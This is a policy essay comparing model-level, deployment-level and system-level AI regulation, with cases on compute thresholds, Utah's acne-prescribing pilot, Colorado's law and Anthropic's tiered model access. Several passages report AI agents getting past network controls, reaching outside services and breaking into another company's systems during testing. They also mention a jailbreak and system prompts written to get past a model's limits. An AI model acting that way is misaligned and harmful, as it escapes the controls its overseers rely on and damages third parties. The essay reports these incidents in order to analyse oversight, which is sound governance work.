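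These safeguards do not always stay with the model. The developer can filter every request a bank sends to its online service, but a bank that downloads the parameters and runs them on its own servers can leave the filters out. The chapter also concerns large-scale dangers, such as help with making biological weapons, so a developer can follow all of it without checking whether the model recommends mortgages fairly.

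The chapter doesn't apply to models without systemic risk, which probably include the bank's 70-billion-parameter model. If the bank built its refund agent on that model, the developer would have no duty to test how the agent handles payments, and the bank would have to decide for itself whether $2,000 was a safe limit.

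## What is the case for overseeing the model?

Supporters of model-level oversight want someone to examine a powerful model before companies build loan tools or refund agents on it. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), an early proposal, called for developers to assess a model's risks before deployment, let outsiders examine its behaviour, and use the results to decide how to release it. It also discussed licences for the most capable models. The EU and California have adopted parts of this approach, but neither requires a licence.

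### From one training run to many products

Training sets a model's parameters, so if a model learns to find security flaws in software or absorbs false information about a real person, every system that uses those parameters starts with the same ability or error. A bank that licenses the model may filter its outputs, but another company may not.

Few companies train the strongest models, so an authority could get to know ten developers well, but not every bank, school and employer that uses their models. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, criticise most model-level rules but accept that the few upstream providers have immense market power and can control the systems they release.

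A developer can also correct a fault for many customers at once. In the earlier example, fifty banks build loan tools on a model that misreads payslips from a certain country. If each bank spends 20 staff-days finding the fault and working around it, the total is 1,000 staff-days, and any bank that misses the fault keeps making bad decisions. The developer could fix it once for all of them. But a developer's mistakes can affect many customers too, and an update that improves the model overall can make it worse at assessing mortgages. A bank that runs its own copy of the parameters also won't get the fix until it installs the new version.

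Once a developer publishes a model's parameters, anyone can download and keep them, and a thief who steals unpublished parameters can keep those too. Nobody can recall the copies. The evaluation organisation METR argues in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that a developer can end some risks by withdrawing a model from the public or telling its own staff to stop using it, but the risk of theft remains for as long as the parameters exist. METR therefore calls training "much less reversible" than use. This is mainly an argument for acting early, since a rule aimed at the model is of little help after thousands of people have downloaded it.

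The claim that flaws come from training is also limited, because companies often fine-tune the models they license. Wang and colleagues point out that nobody can then cleanly separate the fine-tuned model into its original parts to see who caused what. If the Frankfurt bank teaches a model to copy its loan officers' past prejudices, the original developer could not have found that flaw before release.

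### Harm before any product exists

METR argues that powerful AI can be dangerous before its release, because staff may misuse a model, thieves may steal it, or an agent may pursue unintended goals while the developer is still training it. By contrast, car makers test cars before selling them because most of the danger begins when people drive them. METR gave no examples of such AI incidents when it published this argument in January 2025, but there were several by the autumn of 2026.

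OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. During a training task that involved searching for information, an agent sent questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software flagged this within 15 minutes, a person began reviewing it three minutes later, and OpenAI stopped the run after about two and a half hours. This timeline comes from a Japanese news article, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, discusses the company's controls.

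According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), OpenAI then extended the pause to all other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models until it had confirmed the repair and tested the controls further.

A more serious incident happened in July, during an internal cybersecurity test at OpenAI. The company's models got past the controls meant to keep them offline and broke into systems at Hugging Face, another AI company. The model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, so a rule that applied only when a developer supplied a model to customers would not have covered it.

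OpenAI stopped, and so did Anthropic. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that the company had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents of its own.

OpenAI gives three reasons for controlling models especially tightly during research, according to 日本時事新聞. The models have not finished the safety training and reviews required for release. Researchers sometimes run much larger experiments than ordinary customers do, such as one in which 10,000 agents worked on a single mathematics problem. Training also involves huge numbers of actions that no person checks individually.

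In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that structured safety documentation "should be required" before a developer continues any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. In reinforcement learning, a model tries things and is rewarded for good results. A rule based on uses could hardly impose this requirement, because at that stage nobody has decided what the model will be used for.

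These events are better evidence for starting oversight during training than for concentrating it on the model itself. The network restriction that failed in September and the monitoring software that caught the problem are both outside the model's parameters. OpenAI responded by adding blocks in two independent layers. It also now has a central control that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, though this would not have made staff give the order any sooner.

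The pause was also OpenAI's own decision. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) quotes the company as saying it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". OpenAI itself judged when it had met that condition. A legal duty could give that judgement to someone who doesn't lose money while training is paused.

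### Italy's order against ChatGPT

The Italian data protection authority's 2023 order, described earlier, came after the model had been trained. It led to changes in the ChatGPT service, but Sun and colleagues point out that the personal data may already have been embedded in the model, where those changes could not remove it.

If twenty other companies had built products on the same model, an order against one chatbot would have left all twenty products running on parameters shaped by the same data. To deal with the training itself, the authority would have needed a different remedy, such as making OpenAI retrain the model without the data. That would have been expensive and affected users far outside Italy, so a court might well have found it disproportionate. It would have been much cheaper to check the data before training, when OpenAI could still have left some out.

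The order led OpenAI to give people more information and more control over their data, which it could do by changing the service. The case supports model-level oversight for problems that training creates, but those were only part of the authority's complaint.

### What a computation threshold misses

An authority that oversees models has to decide which ones. The EU and California decide largely by how much computation a developer used for training, assuming that more computation makes a model more capable. But developers have found several ways to get more capability from less training.

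In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". The student can gain much of the teacher's ability with far less computation. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) describes how a developer could train a teacher above a legal threshold, never put it on the market, and sell only a student that falls below the threshold. If the teacher took 5 × 10^25 operations and the student 5 × 10^24, the student would be at half the EU's threshold for systemic risk, although its abilities came from a model at five times that threshold. According to the paper, whether this works depends heavily on how thoroughly authorities verify the figures and whether they check for models that a developer keeps to itself.

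Reinforcement learning causes a different problem. Developers can count it, as *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a family of language models, demonstrates with the EU's hardware-based method:

operations = number of processors × seconds × peak operations per second × average utilisation

The report even counts the 32 processors that ran a second model to score the first one's answers during each reinforcement learning stage. Suppose such a group runs for ten days (864,000 seconds) at 40% of a peak of 2 × 10^15 operations per second:

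32 × 864,000 × 2 × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 2.2 × 10^22 operations

That is about 0.2% of 10^25, so it would rarely push a model over the threshold. But according to *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025), the extra training that prepares a model to benefit from more computation at run time can take very little computation and still improve its performance significantly.

At run time, when people use the model, it can write out a long chain of reasoning or produce a hundred answers so that software can pick the best. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares existing training thresholds and finds that none imposes duties based on this computation. It suggests that a capability that takes 10^26 training operations when the model answers in a single pass may take only 10^24 when the model can use more computation at run time. That reduction would take a developer from California's threshold to a tenth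 of the EU's. These figures are illustrative and will not hold for every capability.

*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (March 2025) argued that someone who gave a GPT-4-level model 100,000 times as much run-time computation might be unable to make good use of most of it, but that developers were quickly getting better at doing so. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* cites a report that running models takes about four times as much computation as training them. If so, a rule that counts only training computation ignores about four-fifths of the total.

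The same paper proposes a rough measure that includes both:

score = *a* × log(training operations) + *b* × log(run-time operations)

*a* and *b* are weights. Suppose both are 1 and the logarithms are to base 10. A model trained with 10^26 operations that uses 10^14 per answer scores 26 + 14 = 40. One trained with 10^24 that uses 10^16 per answer also scores 40. The score captures the trade-off, but it would make a poor legal trigger. A customer can often choose how long a model runs for each answer, so the developer might not know at release whether its model would cross the threshold.

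*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* suggests a simpler fix. Legislators could keep a threshold of 10^26 for all models and add a lower one, perhaps 10^24, for models whose further training lets them benefit from heavy computation at run time. A developer could then work out a model's status before release. But most leading models now have such training, so the lower threshold would apply to most of them and cover many more developers.

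### Broad rules and shallow tests

Wang and colleagues argue that a general-purpose model is a poor regulatory target because its uses have so little in common. People use the same model to assess loans and to write children's stories, and these uses raise quite different concerns. A rule that covers both has to leave out the details that make each one risky, so it can address only technical properties such as size and computation. They call such rules "broad in scope, but shallow in substance".

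Wang and colleagues also expect technical triggers to catch the wrong systems. A computation threshold may cover a harmless climate model and miss a misinformation bot that uses little computation. Companies may also switch methods to avoid the rule. When EU legislation targeted crops altered with recombinant DNA, seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation, which cause random mutations. Wang and colleagues think the resulting crops may be at least as risky as the regulated ones. Distilling an AI model to stay below a computation threshold would be a similar way to avoid regulation.

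Testing is also harder for general-purpose models. Validators of the small-business scorecard know what it should predict and what kind of applicant it will score, and they can repeat each other's tests on the same past loans. A general-purpose model has no single task to test. If fifty banks each have forty uses for it, the developer would have to consider 2,000 uses, and any bank's instructions or fine-tuning could change the results. Developers therefore test general abilities such as reasoning, but a model could do very well on a reading test and still misread payslips. Wang and colleagues consider the link between such general tests and real tasks "often quite tenuous".

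For these reasons they want regulators to focus on uses and consequences in most cases. They would accept rules based on technical properties as a last resort if three conditions hold:

- Rules on uses and consequences are impractical.
- The harm is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology.
- The benefits of the rule outweigh its costs.

The case for overseeing the model rests partly on risks such as biological weapons, where a model could reduce the expertise an attacker needs and a penalty after the attack would come too late.

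Unfair mortgage decisions would fail the first condition, because authorities can already act against the lender under fair lending law. The July incident at OpenAI comes much closer to meeting all three. The model broke into another company's systems, and it had no customers or approved use that a regulator could restrict. Wang and colleagues' argument therefore narrows the case for overseeing models to a few severe dangers but leaves that case largely intact.

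### Thresholds as a first filter

The usual defence of computation thresholds is that they should only decide which models get a closer look. A developer can estimate computation before training begins, when there is no model to test, and an authority can check the figure later against hardware records. *Beyond Training* notes that even researchers sympathetic to thresholds also want capability tests and monitoring after release.

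Suppose developers produce 1,000 new models in a year, and ten of them are dangerous. Eight of the ten are among the 25 models above the threshold. The other two are distilled models below it, along with 100 or so models that developers have trained to reason at length. If the tests always work, the choices look like this:

| Which models the authority tests | Tests | Dangerous models found |
|---|---|---|
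| All of them | 1,000 | 10 |
| Those above the threshold | 25 | 8 |
| Those above it, plus those trained to reason at length | About 125 | 8 to 10 |

The threshold captures most of the danger with a fortieth of the work. If it also captures a harmless climate model, an authority can test that model and release it from further duties. But testing won't reveal a dangerous model below the threshold, because nobody tests those models. The European Commission can designate such a model individually, but it first has to find out that the model is dangerous.

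### Designation by capability

Developers already classify models by what they can do. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches a "Critical" level of capability needs safeguards during development, "irrespective of deployment plans". On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the first model to reach this level in cybersecurity. OpenAI had concluded from its evaluations that Astra, with suitable tools and access, could find new flaws in many well-defended computer systems and work out how to attack them without step-by-step human guidance.

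OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document for complying with laws on frontier AI, does depend on legal computation thresholds. The company therefore uses computation to determine some of its legal duties and capability tests to judge how dangerous a model is.

A test like the one for Astra avoids much of the difficulty that Wang and colleagues describe, because testers only need to know whether the model can do one dangerous thing and don't have to list everything people might do with it. But a negative result is less informative than a positive one. If testers fail to get a model to break into a system, others with better tools or more run-time computation may succeed. Testers also can't run the test until the model has had some training, so designation by capability can't replace a trigger that works in advance.

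The developer also classifies its own model, and has a reason to choose a low classification because a high one requires more time and money. Business units in banks had a similar reason to call a model a tool. Outside testers would reduce this problem if they had enough access to the model and the developer could not overrule them.

### Keeping the trigger up to date

Any fixed compute threshold will become outdated. If better methods cut the computation needed for a given capability to a third every year, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years and 3.7 × 10^24 in three, well below the EU's threshold. Meanwhile, cheaper hardware would push more ordinary models above it. Legislators could lower the threshold to cover the more efficient models, but it would then cover even more ordinary ones. Wang and colleagues therefore want regulators to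 be able to revise the whole basis for scrutiny, as well as the number, as evidence changes.

Perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, is one candidate for a new basis. A perplexity of 8 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words. On 30 November 2026 OpenAI proposed using perplexity alongside other tests to judge when a model has reached an agreed limit, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). Because testers measure perplexity on the trained model, a distilled student that predicts text well would have a low perplexity even if its training took little computation.

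Perplexity also doesn't measure what a model gains from reasoning at run time, and fine-tuning can make a model more useful while making it worse at predicting ordinary text. OpenAI has not said what the first limit should be, or what evidence a developer would need to exceed it.

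## What is the case for overseeing the deployment?

An AI that recommends acne treatments poses little danger if a doctor checks each recommendation before the patient sees it, but more if nobody does. The model may be identical in both cases, so regulators can't distinguish them by testing the model alone. Supporters of deployment-level oversight therefore want regulators to look at who uses a system, on whom and with what checks.

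McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, note that traditional safety engineering assesses a system in its context of use. For a self-driving car, that context includes the road layout, speed limits and weather. They call this approach "downstream" safety. "Upstream" work on the most advanced models deals with more general questions, such as whether a model could evade human control.

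### The missing context

In *AI safety is not a model property*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that, with a few exceptions, nobody can say whether a model is safe without specifying how and where people will use it. They are mainly concerned with misuse, such as phishing. A phishing email might tell an employee that a project has an urgent deadline and ask them to open an attachment. The text is ordinary, and the danger is in the attachment, which the model never receives. To prevent this misuse by changing only the model, a developer would have to make it refuse to write any emails.

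A propagandist can similarly create disinformation by asking a model for accurate summaries of news stories and adding the misleading context separately. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research on social media in which true but misleading content increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false content did.

They conclude that the main defences against misuse, such as email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses, belong where attackers use the output. They also favour monitoring accounts. An analyst reviewing hundreds of requests from one customer has much more evidence of bad intent than a model responding to a single request.

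Narayanan and Kapoor accept some exceptions. Sexual images of children are harmful whatever anyone does with them, so developers should train models to refuse requests for them. They also think their argument applies less strongly to accidents and bias. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, objects to blanket statements and argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or deployment. Narayanan and Kapoor don't consider model-level work useless, so the two positions are closer than their titles suggest.

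They recommended that testers give early warning when AI could automate a complex cyberattack, so that others could prepare. This recommendation has become more important since 2024. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement about Astra's hacking abilities was such a warning, based on model testing. Model tests can therefore show which defences people will need, even if most of those defences are outside the model.

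### High test scores and few completed experiments

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubted that information was the main obstacle for a would-be bioterrorist, because much of it was already online and the laboratory work was hard. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested how much language models help beginners in a real laboratory. By then, leading models were outperforming experts on written biology tests.

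The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. Participants worked without guidance in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Their five tasks together resembled the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

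| Result | With language models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 people) | 6.6% (5 people) |
| Succeeded at cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Succeeded at cell culture, among the 128 with high attendance | 79.7% | 62.5% |

Only the last of these differences was statistically significant. People with language models still tended to get further, and a larger share of them completed 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% range was 0.74 to 2.62, so the true effect could be anything from a modest reduction in the chance of success to more than a doubling.

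Part of the gap between test scores and laboratory results came from how beginners used the models. Benchmark questions come from experts who know the right terms, but a novice may not know what to ask or how to recognise a wrong answer. The models gave participants useful instructions for growing cells, but often gave them incorrect sequences and reagents for a task that involved assembling DNA. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model.

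So few people finished that the main result is weak evidence that the models made no difference. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 19% without language models and 40% with them. At the rates they observed, they had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They also split the process into separate tasks and supplied the materials, and the models are now more than a year old. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate.

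The trial is better evidence about testing. A regulator with only the benchmark scores would probably have expected the models to help beginners much more than they did. Specialists and experienced forecasters made a similar mistake when they predicted completion rates of 12% without the models and 27% with them. For the same reason, a bank that buys a loan tool should test it with its own loan officers, who may misread good advice or accept bad advice.

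### Acne prescriptions in Utah

Utah is trying deployment-level oversight on a small scale. In October 2026 it began a one-year pilot in which Nolla Health's AI issues prescriptions to adults with acne. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the AI uses pictures of the patient's face and structured clinical data to choose from a set of preapproved treatments. It can't prescribe oral drugs or treat severe acne. Both that article and Bruce's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026) report that a physician's role changes in three stages.

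| Patients | Physician's review | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves every prescription | Before the patient receives it |
| Up to the 500th | Reviews the AI's decisions daily | Afterwards |
| After the 500th | Reviews a sample weekly | Afterwards |

Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the AI's recommendations in real cases. If they agree with exactly 96%, the physician will object to about four of the first 100 prescriptions and can stop them. The physician will also object to about 16 of the next 400, but only after the AI has issued them. This review schedule may be acceptable for acne creams, where many disagreements are probably about which of two reasonable treatments is better, but it would be reckless for blood thinners.

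One hundred patients are too few to reliably reveal rare errors. If the AI makes a dangerous choice for one patient in 200, the chance that none of the first 100 patients is affected is 0.995^100, or about 61%. For 500 patients, it is about 8%. The second stage is therefore much more likely to expose the problem, but only after a patient has received the prescription.

Utah's contract with Nolla limits the legal relief to the services in Nolla's proposal (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). If Nolla wanted its AI to prescribe tablets, all the parties would have to sign an amendment, even if the model stayed the same. Nolla also may not use its terms of service to exclude liability for harm from the AI's outputs.

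This deals well with changes of purpose, which banks often fail to notice. Changes to the model could be harder to catch, because the three stages are defined by the number of patients rather than the version of the model. If Nolla replaced the model after the 500th patient, the weekly sample might be the first check on the new model, unless the safety protocol required more.

### Colorado's law on consequential decisions

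Colorado's legislators have written use-based rules for many industries at once. Their first AI law, passed in 2024, never took effect. They repealed and replaced it on 14 May 2026, according to LawFuel's *Colorado's AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado's AI Act* (2026). PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) describes the new law as shifting attention from the technology to its outcomes.

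The new law, SB 26-189, covers technology that processes personal data to make, guide or assist decisions about individuals. The duties depend on whether the technology materially influences a "consequential decision" in an area such as lending, hiring, housing, insurance or health care. 葉 (2026), in *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任*, sets out the main provisions:

- **Deployers** must notify people before using the technology for such a decision. After an unfavourable result, they have 30 days to explain the decision and the technology's role in it, and to tell the person how to request a meaningful human review.
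- **Developers** must tell deployers about the technology's intended uses, known limitations, categories of training data and appropriate use.
- **Liability** for discrimination depends on each party's share of the fault. A developer is liable only if the deployer used the technology as intended.
- **Enforcement** belongs to the state's attorney general, and individuals cannot sue under the law. Until 2030, companies have 60 days to correct a violation unless it is deliberate or repeated.

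A bank in Denver would have these duties for a tool that recommends whether to approve a mortgage, but not for using the same model to write newsletters. Whether the duties apply is less clear when mortgage officers ask a general assistant to summarise payslips. The attorney general has proposed a low and a high standard for deciding when an output is more than a trivial factor in a decision. A summary that omits part of someone's income might meet the low standard.

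The law applies from 1 January 2027, as Zweifel-Keegan (2026) confirmed in *A view from DC* on 20 November, but its enforcement is less certain. The AI company xAI sued over the 2024 law in April, and enforcement was on hold in early October, according to Mills (2026) in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*. The attorney general scheduled a hearing on the draft rules for 26 October. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that technology and banking groups want changes because the rules may conflict with existing laws and leave little time to prepare.

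### What deployers can't see or do

A deployer knows what it uses an AI for but usually can't examine the model. Colorado's disclosure duties help, but the developer of a general-purpose model can't describe its limitations for every possible use. The liability rule also gives developers a reason to define intended uses narrowly. If a developer's documents exclude lending and a bank uses the product for lending anyway, the bank may bear all the liability for discrimination that began in training.

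Spreading duties over many small organisations can also make a fault harder to find. Suppose 5,000 small employers use the same hiring tool, which rejects 50% of men and 55% of women with equal qualifications. At an employer with 20 applicants of each sex, the tool would reject about 10 men and 11 women, a difference that could easily be chance. Across all 5,000 such employers, it would reject about 50,000 men and 55,000 women, a difference far too large to be chance. Only the vendor, or an authority that collected every employer's records, could see this pattern.

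Duties for deployers would not stop criminals, because a fraudster will not register "phishing" as a purpose or carry out an impact assessment. Narayanan and Kapoor show that training a model to refuse requests is also a weak defence against fraud. They suggest requiring anyone who hosts a model to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse, a duty that would fall on developers and cloud companies. They admit that this would not be enough, and that nobody understands well how to divide liability for misuse. Deployment rules would also have missed the July break-in by OpenAI's models, which happened during an internal test.

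Lists of regulated uses also take a long time to write and change. EU legislators postponed the duties for their list of high-risk uses until December 2027. Colorado passed the first version of its law in 2024, but by early December 2026 no company had been required to comply with either version. Utah avoids this delay by negotiating over one product at a time, but doing that for every employer and bank in the state would be hard.

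### When a weak rule makes AI less safe

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, use game theory to examine what happens when a regulator sets standards for only one of the companies that build a product. Their model has three players: a regulator, a developer that creates a general-purpose AI, and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use, such as assessing loans. They move in this order:

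1. The regulator announces a minimum level of safety for the developer, the specialist or both.
2. The developer and the specialist agree how to share the revenue.
3. The developer decides how much to invest in safety, or drops out.
4. The specialist decides how much safety to add, or drops out. If either company drops out, both earn nothing.

In the simplest version, revenue rises with the product's final safety, and each further improvement costs more than the last. If the developer raises safety to *g*, the specialist raises it to *S*, and they share the revenue equally, their profits are:

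developer's profit = ½*S* − *g*²

specialist's profit = ½*S* − (*S* − *g*)²

Without regulation, the developer stops at 0.25, because further improvement would cost more than it earned. The specialist adds another 0.25 and stops for the same reason, so the final level is 0.50. The table applies the formulas to several possible rules.

| Minimum safety level | Developer's level | Final level | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
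|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Specialist: 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Specialist: 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.200 | 0.040 |
| Specialist: 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Specialist: 0.70 | 0.11 | 0.70 | 0.338 | 0 |
| Developer: 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.313 |
| Developer: 0.50; specialist: 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Requiring the specialist to reach a safety level of at least 0.40 lowers safety from 0.50 to 0.40. The developer can now invest nothing in safety, because the specialist must reach 0.40 anyway. It loses a little revenue but saves the whole cost of its own safety work. The specialist pays for all the safety and still makes a small profit, so it stays in the market but does no more than the law requires.

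In this example, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.50 has this effect. A lower minimum changes nothing, because the developer would lose too much revenue by cutting its investment. A minimum above 0.50 makes the product safer, but if it applies only to the specialist, the developer can leave the specialist with no profit. Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak rule for the specialist backfires however the two companies divide the revenue, as long as each gets a share. They also find the effect in simulations where companies invest in performance as well as safety.

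Both companies do better in the last row than without regulation. An informal promise could not achieve this, because the specialist moves last and would save money by doing less than it promised. A rule that binds both companies removes this temptation. This may help explain why some AI companies ask for regulation.

The model is a warning about how to design rules, and there is no evidence yet that any AI law has backfired in this way. It treats safety as a single number that either company can improve. In practice, a bank often can't repair an AI model that its developer has neglected. It might buy a different one instead, which would give the developer a reason to keep investing. The model also assumes that safer products earn more, which is doubtful when the harm falls on rejected applicants who aren't the bank's customers.

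Even so, the main lesson is plausible. Legislators who set a standard for deployers should check that it is stricter than what companies already do and consider what developers will stop doing in response. Colorado's law places duties on both, but developers' duties are mostly to provide information and don't set a minimum level of safety.

### Regulators who already know the field

Many industries already have a regulator who can enforce deployment rules. Bank examiners regularly inspect lenders, and the OCC has suggested to its examiners that banks may rate AI by how it is used. Medical licensing authorities know which treatments are routine and which need a doctor. These regulators already supervise thousands of small organisations, so it is less of a problem that deployment rules spread duties so widely. Many of the laws they enforce, such as those on fair lending, apply to new tools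 without anyone having to list them.

Utah's arrangement relies on this expertise. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy cannot relax a rule alone and has to work with the agency that regulates the industry, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. The office's director told Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) that states already have laws on what each health profession may do, which gave Utah a legal basis for authorising an earlier pilot.

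That pilot, with Doctronic, also shows that the experts may hear about a project too late. Utah agreed in January 2026 to let Doctronic's AI automate routine prescription renewals. In April the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in a letter that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* lists the pilot as still in its first phase, in which a practitioner authorises every request. For the acne pilot, Nolla worked with the medical board before the launch.

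Sector regulators' powers also have limits. Sara Gerke, a law professor, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own rules but not federal ones, and asked whether Nolla's AI is a medical device that needs federal review. A medical board could stop a clinic from using a faulty AI, but it generally cannot make the model's developer fix the fault for everyone else.

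## What is the case for overseeing the system or the developer?

In November 2026 Anthropic released one trained model as two products. Anyone can use Claude Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that do beneficial work in those fields can apply for Claude Mythos 5.2, which has looser safeguards. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) calls them "the same underlying model". A register of models would therefore have one entry for both, even though someone who wants help breaking into a company's computers can get access only to Fable 5.2.

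Supporters of system-level oversight want regulators to examine what people can use, including the filters, tools, permissions and access rules around a model. Others would start with the company that trains the model, because it also chooses most of these for its own products.

### One model, two levels of access

Anthropic has sold its strongest model in two versions since June. Its *System Card* (2026) for the first pair, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, reports how much difference the safeguards made. Fable 5 is a system with at least two language models, because when its filters detect a request about a sensitive subject such as hacking, the system passes the request to an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8.

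Anthropic ran all three products on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 programming tasks, and tried each task five times.

| Product | Average score |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 88.0% |
| Fable 5 | 84.3% |
| Opus 4.8 | 82.7% |

The filters redirected 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts, which pulled its score down towards Opus 4.8's. On another programming test, the two versions of the new model scored almost the same (80.3% and 80%). But on hacking tasks, such as turning a software flaw into a working attack, Mythos 5 was far ahead of Opus 4.8, while Fable 5 did about as well as it.

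A regulator who tested only Mythos 5 would overestimate what the public could do with Fable 5, but testing only Fable 5 would not show what a thief could do with the parameters. Anthropic chose which version to test based on the question, and concluded that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers with chemical or biological weapons.

Changing the safeguards can also be a remedy. The United States imposed export controls after someone found a jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's safeguards. Fable 5 came back on 1 July with a new filter that stops this technique "in over 99% of cases", according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). But if an attacker can keep trying, and each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts is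 about 63%. The company would also have to notice the failed attempts and close the account, which is another safeguard outside the model.

In August Anthropic loosened a different filter, cutting the number of biology requests that Fable 5 blocked by about 85%, because the filter was stopping too many harmless ones (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). The filter still covers fields such as virology and toxicology. The change may well have been sensible, but a rule triggered only by new parameters would not have given any official a reason to check it.

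Access can also depend on the task. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the September versions describes Claude Security, a product that scans a customer's code for flaws and suggests repairs for a person to review. It runs on Mythos 5.1 and is open to all of Anthropic's enterprise customers, including those without direct access to Mythos 5.1. So the same parameters are available to the public behind filters, to vetted specialists with fewer filters, and to many businesses for one defensive purpose.

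### How much difference does the software make?

Tools can make a model more capable as well as less dangerous. Mythos 5 scored 59.0% without tools and 64.5% with them on Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult academic test.

The software that gives a model its instructions, tools and memory is often called a harness. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro, a test of realistic programming tasks, in a standard harness and 55.4% in Anthropic's own, Claude Code. According to the same paper, researchers often present gains of two to four percentage points as meaningful advances in models. The gap was wider in *PolyWorkBench* (2026), a test of office work in several languages, where Claude Opus 4.8 completed 92.3% of the tasks in one harness and 69.8% in another.

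Other experiments found much smaller effects. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) tested three models on long AI research tasks, each in three harnesses. Changing the harness moved a model's best score in three tries by at most 0.035 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the models ranked the same in every harness. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) cites a benchmark on which scores varied by 4.9 points across five harnesses with the same model, but by 16.8 points across twelve models in the same harness. It also describes a harness that scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the test software and 73.4% with a full one. Some of the large differences between harnesses may therefore come from poor connections to the test software.

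On this evidence, the choice of model usually affects performance more than the choice of harness, which supports testing models first. But these benchmarks measure whether a system can complete a task, and the harm it can do also depends on what its operator allows. If our bank raised its refund agent's limit from $200 to $2,000, the agent could do more harm, but its benchmark scores would stay the same.

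### AlienChat

The AlienChat case shows how much an app's developers can change without training a model. Yangtse Evening Post's *“国内首例AI服务提供者涉黄案”二审宣判* (2026) summarises the facts in the Shanghai court's first judgment. From May 2023, the developers connected their companion app to a language model from outside China. They wrote and revised system prompts to get past the model's moral limits so that it would keep producing sexual content. They also promoted the app with a ranking of popular characters and rewards for users who created them.

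About 116,000 people registered, and 24,000 of them paid a total of more than 3.63 million yuan. Examiners sampled 12,495 chat segments from 150 paying users and classed 3,618 (29%) as obscene. These came from 141 of the 150 users, so the content was a normal part of the paid service. The court also found that the developers had failed to review the output or take measures to prevent such material, according to China Daily.

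Both developers appealed against their September 2025 convictions. *China's First AI Pornography Case Is Adjourned at Second-Instance Trial* (Zhang, 2026) reported that the appeal court adjourned in January 2026 to wait for expert opinions on technical issues. On 3 December the court changed the offence from producing obscene materials for profit to producing and disseminating them, and left the sentences at four years and 18 months.

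Sun and colleagues, writing before the appeal ruling, interpret the case as placing fault with the system's developer, not the underlying model. That fairly describes who went to prison and why. But the company that trained the model was not a defendant, so the verdict doesn't show that the company had done enough to prevent this use.

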